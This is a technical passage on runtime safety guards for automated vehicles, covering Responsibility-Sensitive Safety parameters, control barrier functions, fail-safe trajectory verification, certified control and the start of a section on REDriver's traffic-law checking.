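Hoffmann and colleagues prove that the extended rules also prevent collisions, provided that every vehicle follows RSS and the guard predicts the shutdown correctly. They did not test the second condition, because they triggered the faults themselves and assumed that a predictor or lookup table would give the warning. A false warning would make the car slow down unnecessarily, but the extension limits this slowdown by making the car brake only as hard as the remaining time requires.

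NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, a filtering guard, is similar to RSS. It assigns each road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop, and restricts the car's commands so that these procedures remain free of collisions. RSS mostly treats movement along and across the lane separately, while Safety Force Field treats steering and acceleration together. A sample program in NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference* plots the possible combinations of steering and acceleration, marks each as safe or unsafe, and shows the car's command before and after correction.

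### Who chooses the parameters

The proof holds for any set of parameters, but its practical value depends on choosing realistic ones. Suppose the rear car in the worked example follows at 40.4 m on a wet road and can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4 m/s². If the front car has better tyres and brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will hit it at 10.5 m/s, about half the rear car's original speed, even though it followed the rules as its guard calculated them.

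Setting every parameter to its physical extreme would avoid this but make driving impractical. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, with separate values for wet or icy roads and for automated cars, which can respond faster than people. This is reasonable because a proof cannot determine how much risk to accept. The guard must still detect whether the road is wet or icy to apply the right values.

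The engineering association IEEE (2022) has published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, which applies to safety models in general, not only RSS. It lists the kinds of limit that developers must consider in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake or how fast a pedestrian may cross. In its overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and happens at "a credible or measurable rate". It also cites a German regulation under which an automated vehicle may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that figure in the worked example would add 5 m to the minimum distance.

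The standard does not set most of the parameter values. Among the studies IEEE reviewed, one puts pedestrians' average speed on a crosswalk at 1.5 m/s and another at 1.93 m/s, but one group of sources gives a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. A guard that assumed 12.4 m/s everywhere would leave a car almost unable to drive through a town. Developers can instead derive limits from recorded traffic, as *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) does for four scenarios. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and checking the values. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment to the main standard that covers more scenarios and types of road user. The working group's voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and NVIDIA, which suggests the approach has support beyond Mobileye.

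### Perception errors and hidden road users

The formula needs accurate distances and speeds. If the guard in the worked example overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, it will accept a gap about 5 m too short. If perception misses the front car, the guard will not brake. The IEEE 2846 working group's page, *WG*, lists perception and prediction errors as outside the standard's scope.

Mobileye proposes using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers could then validate perception with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of the billion hours they would need to test the whole car. That estimate depends on how independent the two systems are. Heavy rain, for instance, can impair cameras and lidar at the same time.

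Hidden road users are harder to deal with because better sensors do not help. RSS requires the car to assume that someone may be in any place it cannot see, but lets it assume that this person will behave reasonably. At a blind junction, for example, the car can assume a top speed for crossing traffic and move forward slowly enough to be safe if a vehicle arrives at that speed. For a child hidden behind a parked car, the 2017 paper lets the car assume that the child will not run into the road.

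This last assumption is hard to defend on a residential street, but without it cars would have to drive slowly. The child-sized dummy in the US track test is in view for about 1.6 s before it reaches the middle of the car's path. With the response time, acceleration and braking of the worked example, a car would be guaranteed to stop for such a child only at about 23 km/h or less. Driving at that speed past every row of parked cars may be right near a school but too cautious on a main road. RSS allows either choice, because the assumed limits may vary with the place.

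A similar problem arises on motorways when the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, not counting its response time. Drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS lets the car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption is wrong and the car cannot swerve too, it may hit the stationary vehicle without either vehicle being responsible under the rules.

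### Overcaution in dense traffic

In the worked example, each car needs 40.4 m plus its own length of about 4.6 m, so a lane moving at 20 m/s could carry 1,600 cars an hour. If the cars could rely on braking at 6 m/s², it could carry about 2,700. A 40 m gap in busy traffic also encourages other drivers to pull into it. Each time one does, the distance becomes too short and the guard brakes the car, which slows the traffic behind. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) acknowledges that overcautious assumptions would worsen traffic flow and annoy other drivers, and says the right balance varies between cultures.

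Part of the excess comes from assuming weak brakes. Hoffmann and colleagues describe work by Sidorenko and others that shortens the distances by using the vehicles' actual braking ability instead of a cautious minimum. Cutting the response time from 0.5 s to 0.1 s also reduces the minimum distance in the worked example, from 40.4 m to 28 m. Running part of the driving system on a remote computer increases the distance because network delay adds to the response time. A delay of 0.1 s on top of the original 0.5 s would add about 3 m. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the rules to this arrangement.

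## Barrier functions for lane keeping and distance keeping

Unlike Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, with its fixed minimum braking, a control barrier function produces a response that grows gradually as the safety margin shrinks. It is a formula that turns the state of the car into a single number, h, which is zero or positive in a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. The guard allows h to fall no faster than in proportion to its own size:

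ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and γ is a rate constant chosen by the engineers. If h starts at h₀, it stays at or above h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds. That quantity keeps shrinking but never becomes negative, so the car stays in the safe set.

This works only if every state in the safe set has at least one available command that obeys the rule. The safe set must therefore contain only recoverable states. Finding a suitable h is usually the hardest part of the design.

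### Braking for a stopped obstacle

Suppose a car at speed v is approaching a stopped obstacle at distance d and can brake at up to b. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), so a natural choice is

h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance that would be left over after the hardest possible stop. If the car's acceleration is a, then ḣ = −v − v·a/b. Putting this into the rule gives a limit on the acceleration:

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

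At v = 20 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 73.3 m | 40 m | 6 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the driving system commands a constant 20 m/s, the guard starts to brake 53.3 m from the obstacle. Its braking reaches 3.5 m/s² after one second and 4.8 m/s² after two, and peaks at about 5.4 m/s². The intervention grows continuously, without separate guard levels like DeepGuard's.

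The rate constant γ determines how early the guard acts. With γ = 2, braking starts at 43.3 m and builds up faster, while with γ = 0.5 it starts at 73.3 m. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, note that engineers usually tune such constants by hand and leave them fixed, which often makes the filter too conservative. They train a neural network to adjust the constants together with the controller.

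In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) explain why the rule lets h fall. Some earlier barrier methods did not let h fall anywhere in the safe set. In the stopping example, that would force the car to brake at 6 m/s² however far away the obstacle was.

### Choosing the closest permitted command

In most vehicle models, ḣ depends linearly on the command u, so engineers can write it as p + q·u, where p and q depend on the current state. Like other filtering guards, this one then picks the permitted command closest to u_des, the driving system's own:

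minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to p + q·u ≥ −γh,

This is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly. When there is only one command to set, as in the stopping example, the guard doesn't need to search for a solution. It applies the lower of the requested acceleration and the limit.

Ames and colleagues also put the driving goal into the same problem. Their adaptive cruise control tries to reach a set speed of 22 m/s. The program may miss this target with a penalty, but it must always satisfy the barrier rule, so the car slows down when the two conflict.

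The distance property requires a gap of at least 1.8 s to the car in front. The obvious barrier, h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap in metres and v is the following car's speed in m/s, ignores the limits of the brakes. A car travelling at 22 m/s, exactly 1.8 s behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, would have to brake at 6.7 m/s² to stay 1.8 s behind. In simulation, a controller with this barrier exceeded the comfort limits on acceleration and braking.

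Ames and colleagues therefore derived barriers that include a braking limit. If the car can brake at only 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) and the car ahead holds its speed, it must begin braking at a gap of about 51 m, compared with the 40 m that the 1.8 s rule requires. It needs still more room if the car ahead might brake.

### Lane keeping and cruise control together

Lane-keeping and distance-keeping guards that each work correctly alone can interfere with each other when combined, because a car's speed affects how it responds to steering, and turning has a small effect on its forward acceleration. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) proves that a car can stay in its lane and keep a safe distance at the same time, within stated limits.

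For lane keeping, the car must stay within 0.9 m of the lane centre, with limits on its sideways speed, heading error and yaw rate (how fast it turns). For distance keeping, the gap must be at least 1.8 s plus 0.1 m. The researchers connect the two with a "contract":

- The lane-keeping part may assume that the speed stays between 15 and 30 m/s. In return, it keeps the car's sideways speed below 1 m/s and its yaw rate below 0.3 rad/s.
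- The distance-keeping part may assume that turning changes the forward acceleration by no more than the product of those two limits, 0.3 m/s². In return, it keeps the speed within the agreed range.

Each part then has its own barrier, which works for anything the other part is allowed to do. For lane keeping, a program searched for a polynomial h that meets the conditions at every permitted speed and road curvature. For distance keeping, the same method gave unnecessarily long following distances, so the researchers derived the barrier from the physics of braking.

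The two constraints are compatible because they use different commands. One quadratic program computes the steering angle, and the other computes the force at the wheels. If the car starts in both safe sets, it stays in both and satisfies every property as long as the assumptions hold.

The proof assumes flowing motorway traffic in which the speed never falls below 15 m/s, so it does not cover stopping behind a queue. It also assumes that both cars brake at no more than 0.25 g and that, at 22 m/s, the road's curve radius is at least 220 m.

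The researchers tested the controller in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, on a curved road behind a car that changed speed. The controller satisfied every property, although CarSim's model of the car is much more complex than the one in the proof. They also ran a preliminary test on small laboratory robots and left tests on a full-size car for later work. Ames and colleagues mention that similar optimisation-based controllers have run on scale cars.

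### A full-size car and slow steering

Tests on a full-size car came later and covered only lane keeping. Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, define safety by the corners of the car because an angled car takes up more of the lane. The exact safe set has sharp corners that a barrier function cannot match, so they use the largest ellipse that fits inside a close approximation of the set. The ellipse allows a car pointing straight ahead to be 0.60 m off centre, although the lane has room for 0.85 m.

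On a closed track, a driver tried to steer out of a virtual lane 3.5 m wide at 6, 8 and 10 m/s. The filter kept the car in the lane each time, with sideways acceleration below 2 m/s². The car left the ellipse slightly in places because the model ignores tyre slip and flexibility in the steering, but the margin between the ellipse and the lane edge was large enough to cover these errors. The researchers note that higher speeds would need a model that includes both effects.

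Such a filter can fail when the steering responds slowly. Chen, Vörös and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Lane-Keeping with Lag-compensating Control Barrier Functions*, simulated the same kind of filter at 10 m/s on a car whose steering has a lag of 0.3 s. The car left the safe set, although the filter kept a car without the lag inside it.

The proposed remedy for the lag is to apply the barrier to the car's predicted state, calculated as the current state plus 0.3 s times that state's rate of change. This kept the car safe in simulation. A second method also kept it safe, but with larger steering angles and a smaller safe set. A third failed because its formula required an unlimited steering angle. Even the best of the three left the car with a smaller safe set than it had without the lag.

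Delay matters for braking too. In the stopping example, h leaves out the 10 m that the car covers during the 0.5 s delay assumed earlier. When the guard calculates a margin of 10 m and limits itself to 3 m/s², the actual margin may be zero. Engineers can correct this by subtracting another v × 0.5 s from h.

### Tyre grip

A guard that overestimates the road's grip can start braking early and still fail to prevent a collision. If the road in the stopping example allows a deceleration of only 3 m/s², the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s even with full braking from 53.3 m away.

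Braking and turning also share the tyres' limited grip. If the tyres can provide 7 m/s² in total, a car braking at 6 m/s² has only √(7² − 6²) = 3.6 m/s² left for turning. The proof by Xu and colleagues omits this limit because their model treats steering and braking forces as independent. At 22 m/s, their tightest bend needs 2.2 m/s² sideways and their hardest braking needs 2.5 m/s², or 3.3 m/s² combined. A dry road provides more than twice that, but a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 provides only 2.9 m/s², so the car could slide even while obeying both constraints.

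In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) built a barrier function to prevent a car from spinning out. Its safe set is an ellipse of recoverable combinations of yaw rate and sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. They tested it on a full-size car whose independent motors and four-wheel steering simulated a friction coefficient of 0.3.

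A driver drifted in circles and figures of eight. While the car was well inside the ellipse, the filter made little change to the driver's inputs. Near the edge, it added up to 5.5 rad (315°) of countersteering at the steering wheel and cut the driving torque by up to 407 Nm. When the researchers simulated one stretch of the drive with only the driver's inputs, the car spun. Calculations took less than 50 microseconds on average. The filter assumed a fixed friction coefficient, and the researchers left adapting it for later work.

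### Learned barriers that look further ahead

A barrier based only on the distance to the road edge is short-sighted. On a straight, it gives no reason to slow down for the bend ahead. An alternative is to calculate the smallest margin that the car will have over the next few seconds if it drives as well as possible:

V(x) = max over commands of (min over time of the margin).

If V is positive, the car can stay on the road for that period. V can replace h in the barrier rule. A car near its limits needs about eight state variables, too many for an exact calculation, so researchers train neural networks to approximate V.

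*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew et al., 2026) improved the training of a predictive safety filter by concentrating on trajectories that only just stay on the road. With a small network and short training, this reduced the failure rate from 66% to 30%. Longer training reduced it to 8%, still far too high for a filter that has to work alone.

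On a full-size car, the filter let a driver reach 13.5 m/s on the straights of a small oval and slowed the car to 9.7 m/s as it entered the bends, which had a radius of 12 m. Taking these bends at 13.5 m/s would require a lateral acceleration of 15 m/s², well beyond what ordinary tyres can provide. The car stayed within the road edges, and each calculation took about 3 ms.

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one network for a safety filter to use across many roads and levels of grip. The network's inputs include the shape of the road ahead and an assumed friction coefficient. In simulation, a deliberately overaggressive controller left the track in every run without the filter. With the filter and the correct friction coefficient, it stayed on the track in every run, including on 11 tracks not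 in the training data. It averaged 13.07 m/s, compared with 13.16 m/s with filters trained separately for each track.

The results were much worse when the assumed friction was wrong:

| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

Overestimating the grip makes the filter intervene too little. Underestimating it can also be unsafe, because corrections designed for a slippery road can push a car with better grip off the track. The filter tolerated errors of about 0.10 in the assumed friction. A more cautious version used the worst value within 10% of the assumed friction. When the estimate was right, this version also kept every car on the track, and the cars averaged 12.66 m/s on the new tracks.

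The researchers then asked a professional driver to try to leave a marked-out course in a full-size car. The filter kept the car on the course in every session, at up to 20.8 m/s and close to 1 g of acceleration. It changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, but only 15% of the time in the states with the most margin. It worked with friction settings between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.92. The researchers did not test the larger friction errors that caused failures in simulation.

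Because the network only approximates V, a learned barrier lacks the proof that made barrier functions attractive. Sahin and colleagues therefore call theirs uncertified and rely on test results. Their barrier also keeps only the car's centre of gravity on the course, so a wheel could still cross the edge.

Learning can also help when nobody can write down what counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai (2025) give tailgating as an example. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, they infer the safe set from recordings of experts. The resulting barrier did about as well in four test environments as one trained with the correct safety labels.

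### Staying in the lane or avoiding a collision

Sometimes no command satisfies every property. Suppose a stationary car appears 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s. With braking alone, even at 6 m/s², the moving car would hit it at 6.3 m/s. The moving car could still swerve past, because the 2 m sideways move considered for emergency braking takes only about 18 m of road at this speed. But the lane-keeping barrier rules out the swerve, and the distance barrier is already negative, so a quadratic program that treats both as strict limits has no solution.

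The contract by Xu and colleagues does not resolve this conflict, because it assumes that the car starts in both safe sets. Their distance barrier controls only the force at the wheels, so it could not make the car swerve anyway.

One remedy is to add a penalty term that lets the program break a constraint. The filter that Dallas and colleagues designed to prevent spinouts includes such a term, which keeps the problem solvable but weakens the guarantee. With two safety properties, engineers could set a small penalty for leaving the lane and a very large one for a collision, so that the program breaks the lane constraint first. The right penalties depend on the traffic, however, because crossing into an empty lane is a minor violation, while crossing into oncoming traffic could cause a worse crash than the one the car avoids. The filter would need a separate barrier for the vehicles in the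 other lane, and reliable data about them.

Another remedy is to prepare a fallback in advance. The filter by Sahin and colleagues tests 129 possible commands at each step and applies the permitted one closest to the driver's command. If none is permitted, it uses a recovery manoeuvre that a second network learned during the same training.

*Sideslip-Conditioned Drift Trajectory Planning with Flow Matching and Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a method that accepts some violations for a limited time. It uses separate barriers for the road edges, tyre grip and steering limits, and checks a whole planned trajectory against them. A plan passes if every barrier holds again after 1 s and none gets worse before then. A car that is already off the road must be back on it within 2 s. This suits a car drifting on an empty track. In traffic, a guard could apply such a rule only to properties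 like lane keeping, because a car cannot undo a collision.

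## Fail-safe trajectories: keeping a verified way to stop

Barrier functions can leave a car with no permitted command, because they check each command only when it arrives. A guard can avoid this by planning an escape before the car needs one. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a guard that accepts a planned trajectory only if it can also find a fail-safe trajectory, a second manoeuvre that branches off the plan and ends where the car can stay safe indefinitely, usually at a standstill. If the guard cannot find one for a new plan, the car follows the last fail-safe trajectory the guard found.

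The method uses online verification: the guard proves a plan safe while the car is driving, for the traffic around it at that moment. It enforces "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Like the property behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), legal safety is weaker than "no collision".

### Where other road users could be

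The guard first computes the reachable set of each road user, which contains every position they could occupy at each future moment. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020), the doctoral thesis behind the method, uses a simplified motion model that allows everything a real vehicle can do and somewhat more, so the computed set may be too large but never too small. The guard then removes behaviour that breaks traffic rules, which Pek based mainly on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Vehicles may not reverse in their lane, move into a lane with oncoming traffic, or merge in front of the guarded car without leaving a safe distance. Pedestrians may walk along the edge of the road but may only cross it roughly at right angles. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the guard stops assuming that they will obey it.

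The set of positions a vehicle could reach grows quickly. For example, if a van is travelling at 10 m/s, can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², and may exceed a 50 km/h limit by up to 20%, its possible positions span 5 m of road after one second, 19 m after two and 36 m after three.

This growth caused problems for earlier guards of this kind. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) had already shown in test drives that a car could check its plans against reachable sets. But a plan several seconds long will often cross one of the sets near its end, and a guard that rejects such a plan leaves the car with no plan to follow. Pek and colleagues therefore verify only the first part of the plan and attach the fail-safe trajectory to it.

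### One planning cycle

Suppose a car is 30 m from a junction at 10 m/s, and the van is approaching from the side, 50 m from the same junction. The car needs 0.3 s before it begins to brake and then slows at 4 m/s², so it can stop in 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 m. The driving system produces a new plan every 0.6 s, as in the team's city scenarios. One cycle could then run as follows:

- **0 s:** The driving system submits a plan that starts at 0.6 s and takes the car across the junction at a steady 10 m/s. The car would be in the junction from 3.0 to 4.2 s. At its present speed the van would arrive at 5 s, so the plan looks safe.
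- **0.02 s:** The guard has computed the van's reachable set. If the van accelerated, it could arrive at 3.3 s and hit the car, so the guard cannot verify the whole plan.
- **0.02 s:** The guard finds the last point on the plan from which the car can still stop before the junction. The car would reach this point at 1.45 s.
- **0.04 s:** The guard has planned a stop that begins at 1.45 s and ends at the edge of the junction at 4.25 s. It stores this stop together with the first part of the plan.
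- **0.6 s:** The car starts to follow the stored plan.

In the next cycle the driving system submits another plan. If the van has slowed down by then, the guard may be able to verify the crossing, in which case the new plan replaces the old one. If no replacement arrives by 1.45 s, the car starts to brake. The driving system keeps planning while the car brakes, and the car resumes normal driving as soon as the guard verifies a new plan.

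The calculation times in this example come from *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) and are averages from a test on recorded traffic. Predicting the traffic took 20.1 ms, and planning the fail-safe trajectory took 16.1 ms. The planner is fast because it treats movement along the road and movement across it as two separate problems, each of a type that computers can solve reliably.

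A fail-safe trajectory can also swerve into another lane before stopping. Under the paper's limits, moving 3.5 m sideways takes √(2 × 3.5/8) + 0.3 = 1.24 s. At 15 m/s the car covers 18.5 m in that time, whereas braking for a stationary obstacle takes 32.6 m. If the next lane is free, the guard can let the driving system continue for another 14 m before intervening.

The guard finds the latest safe moment to act by determining which states are recoverable. It counts a state as recoverable if the car has room either to brake behind the vehicle ahead or to swerve round it. This test misses some recoverable states, but in one simulated city scenario the boundary was at most 3.1 m more conservative than necessary.

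### Why a safe option always remains

The proof is by induction over the planning cycles. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place, so its first fail-safe trajectory is to stay there. Suppose the car has a verified fail-safe trajectory in some cycle. If the guard verifies the next plan, that plan comes with its own fail-safe trajectory; otherwise, the car still has the old one.

The old trajectory stays valid as long as other road users act legally, because it avoids every position they could legally have reached by each moment. This holds even if the driving software crashes or the guard runs out of time, because the stored manoeuvre needs no further calculation.

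The proof depends on assumptions about the traffic, the sensors and the car itself:

- Other road users obey the rules in the model. This includes drivers behind the car, who must keep their distance, so the guard may brake without checking whether they can stop.
- The sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view, and measurement errors stay within known bounds. The map must also be complete.
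- The car can follow the trajectory. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles to allow for steering and braking errors, but do not develop this.

The guard can assume that a vehicle is about to appear from beyond the range of its sensors. In the test on recorded traffic, it placed these phantom vehicles at the edge of its view, 150 m along the road and 100 m to the side. The guard could also add phantom pedestrians to account for people hidden behind parked cars, but choosing what speed to assume for them would be as difficult as it is in RSS.

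### Tests on a track and in recorded traffic

In August 2018, the team carried out 127 test drives in a BMW 7 Series on a closed track, at up to 15 m/s and partly in heavy rain. The obstacles were foam dummies, while moving vehicles and pedestrians were simulated. In some runs, the team deliberately made the driving system choose random speeds, weave from side to side and not react to a foam car in its lane. The guard stopped the car just short of the dummy or steered round it, and the car avoided a collision in all 127 drives.

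In one drive, a simulated vehicle cut in about 45 m ahead and then braked hard. The self-driving car was travelling at 12.6 m/s and continued for 3.25 s before it swerved onto the hard shoulder, with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.1 m/s². Verification took 13 to 26 ms in the three drives that Pek and Althoff describe in detail.

The team could not safely test the guard among real traffic, so it recorded three situations in and around Munich and ran the guard on the recordings. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, the guard held the car back until a cyclist had passed, then let it turn ahead of the oncoming vehicles. In a lane change, the guard kept ready a swerve back into the original lane but never used it. In the third situation, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked into the road, and the guard slowed the car in time.

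The researchers repeated the left turn and the pedestrian scenario with three driving systems, one of which ignored all other road users. The guard prevented a collision every time. It intervened far more often with the system that ignored traffic, braking at up to 6 m/s², but the stop at the junction lasted less than 2 s. The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated car, which is an important limitation.

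### How often the guard would intervene

To measure how often the guard would intervene in ordinary driving, the team recorded four trips by a human driver on a 17 km route through Munich and its outskirts. The guard later checked the recordings, treating the driver's current steering and acceleration as the plan for the next 6 s. Pek and Althoff report the trip with the most failed checks. In 21 minutes, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%) failed. The researchers examined each failure by hand.

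| Cause of the failed check | Number | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian stepping into the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | Unjustified |
| Software failed to solve a solvable problem | 14 | Unjustified |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped road | 7 | Unjustified |

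The researchers counted an intervention as justified if the situation was unsafe, even if no collision would have followed. The paper reports no collision on this trip, so most of the 47 "justified" failures were probably also false alarms in the sense used for other guards. Better software could prevent many of the other 54 failures. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s.

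At almost five checks a second, the failures add up to about 21 s of a 21-minute trip. That suggests little lost progress, but the trip probably understates the problem because the driver had the right of way on most of the route. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm* collects comments from five British academics on the 2020 paper. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, noted that in one figure the car was on a fail-safe trajectory more than half the time, which could make it a nuisance and possibly a danger to others. Benjamin Heydecker of University College London expected low speeds and stop-go driving. Both were judging from the published scenarios, which probably overstate the problem because they were short and chosen for their difficulty. A fair test would compare a driverless car's journey times with and without the guard.

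Pek also asked 31 people to try the guard in a driving simulator, where it supervised an adaptive cruise control. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five dangerous motorway scenarios and significantly more comfortable in three. But the supervised cruise control also received data about vehicles cutting in, which the ordinary version did not, so the guard may account for only part of the difference.

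### Legal behaviour and safe stops

Several of the academics objected that people often break traffic rules. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex argued that a system based on how people actually behave could prevent collisions that this one would allow. He said it would be "cold comfort to the families of accident victims" that the car was not to blame.

The guard can partly address this by dropping a rule for a particular person. In the scenario with the phone, the researchers had removed the rule against crossing by the time the pedestrian stepped out. They suggest that a separate prediction program could decide when to drop a rule. But then safety depends on that program, which might not detect the phone or identify a small figure on the pavement as a child. If the guard dropped the rule for every pedestrian, the car would have to slow down beside every busy pavement. The induction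 also fails when someone breaks a rule without warning, because the stored manoeuvre may now lead through the space they occupy. The guard then looks for a new way to avoid the collision or reduce its severity, but neither is guaranteed.

Chrisley also objected to holding the guarded car itself to the rules when a harmless infringement could prevent a serious crash. The team's own work contains such cases. On the recorded trip, the driver passed a pedestrian by moving slightly into the oncoming lane when the guard could find no new fail-safe trajectory within the car's own lane. In one of Pek's simulations, the car could avoid a braking vehicle only by moving onto the hard shoulder. Pek recommends that lawmakers let automated cars use the shoulder in emergencies.

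Harold Thimbleby of Swansea University pointed out that a stationary car is not always safe, for example on a British motorway. The guard can forbid stopping inside a junction, and a fail-safe trajectory may end with the car following another vehicle at a safe distance instead of standing still. However, the guard accepts a stop in a traffic lane because the law requires drivers behind to keep enough distance, which a distracted lorry driver may not do. Engineers could allow stops only on a hard shoulder or in a lay-by, but the guard would then find fewer fail-safe trajectories and reject more plans. A stop can also do harm after a collision, as one of the failures on public roads shows.

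### Learned planners and faster checks

Like a shield, the guard can supervise any driving system, including a neural network. Pek tested this with a program that learned by trial and error when to change lanes on a simulated motorway with about 50 other vehicles. When the program could choose only actions that the guard had verified, it had no collisions in ten drives of just over eight minutes each. It averaged 17.3 m/s, against a target of 19.5 m/s. With the guard switched off, the same program crashed in nine of the ten drives, once after 30 s. This comparison probably exaggerates the guard's benefit, because a program that trains with the guard has little need to learn to avoid collisions itself.

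*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same idea to driving decisions made by a large language model. It discards options that would break traffic rules, based on the most likely movements of other vehicles, and rules out collisions using those vehicles' full reachable sets. It computes fail-safe trajectories in parallel. The guarantee still covers only road users who behave as the assumed traffic rules and models allow.

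Busy traffic slows the calculation because the guard needs a reachable set for each road user. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, start with a coarse model that gives a quick but overcautious answer, then refine the model as time allows. If time runs short, the guard rejects some safe plans but does not accept unsafe ones.

### Making the planner supply the evidence

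Finding a safe manoeuvre is usually much harder than checking one, so a guard can be simpler if the driving system finds the manoeuvre. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each part of the driving system that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe trajectory. The guard only checks whether this trajectory overlaps the space that other road users could occupy in the worst case.

Such a guard still relies on the driving system's list of objects, so it shares any perception errors. McDermid pointed out that Pek and colleagues' guard probably has the same problem. Chow, Richmond and colleagues try to solve it in *Certified Control* by requiring evidence from the sensors. The driving system must submit a certificate containing its proposed action and selected sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the driving system can choose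 which ones to submit but cannot alter them.

To drive straight ahead, for example, the driving system submits lidar points from across the lane as its certificate. Each point is evidence that the laser beam met nothing before reaching it. The guard checks that the points are far enough away, cover the whole lane and leave no wide gaps. If the driving system has overlooked an obstacle, it cannot supply points from behind that obstacle, so a gap remains and the guard rejects the certificate.

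Chow and colleagues tested this on a model car, using confetti as snow. The driving system left out the points that came from confetti, and the guard accepted the rest as proof of a clear road. The researchers also used thin cables to represent fallen branches and made the driving system mistake them for snow. The guard detected the resulting gap and blocked the car. The guard needed 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that prepared the certificate.

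The sensor's resolution limits the evidence. With the settings in the paper, the check could rule out obstacles as narrow as 3.5 cm at 3.7 m, but only those at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance from 70 mph (113 km/h). At that distance, it could rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Requiring denser points would help, but it would make the certificates larger and the checks slower. The guard also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it would block the car for either.

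Evidence for lane markings is weaker, because painted lines mark a lane only by convention. The guard checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed camera image. On recordings from real cars, it caught several errors by the lane-detection software openpilot, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or other cars hid it. Each check took about 0.18 s, which is too slow for road use without further work.

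Certified control and fail-safe trajectories address different weaknesses. The lidar certificate shows that the lane is clear now, but not that it will stay clear when other vehicles move. Chow and colleagues suggest adding the RSS rules to the certificates to address this. Blocking an unsafe action also doesn't determine what the car should do instead, and a stored fail-safe trajectory would provide that action.

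## REDriver: repairing a planned trajectory before it breaks a rule

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that compares each planned trajectory with a country's traffic laws, finds the point where the plan comes too close to breaking one, and shifts that point before the car gets there. The guard edits only the part of the plan that causes the problem, whereas a fail-safe trajectory replaces a doubtful plan with a different manoeuvre, usually a stop.

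REDriver was built for Apollo, where the planning module sends its trajectory to the control module as a message. REDriver intercepts the message and passes on either the original trajectory or a repaired one. A second check, after the control module, corrects commands that are not part of a trajectory, such as those for fog lights and hazard lights, if a law requires it. Both checks treat Apollo's modules as black boxes, so Apollo's code stays the same.

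### Writing a traffic law as a formula

REDriver expresses the laws in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation that lets a computer evaluate statements about how measured quantities change over time. An STL formula compares signals such as speed or distance with fixed numbers, combines the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. The operator □ means "at every moment", and ◇[0,3] means "at some moment in the next 3 seconds".

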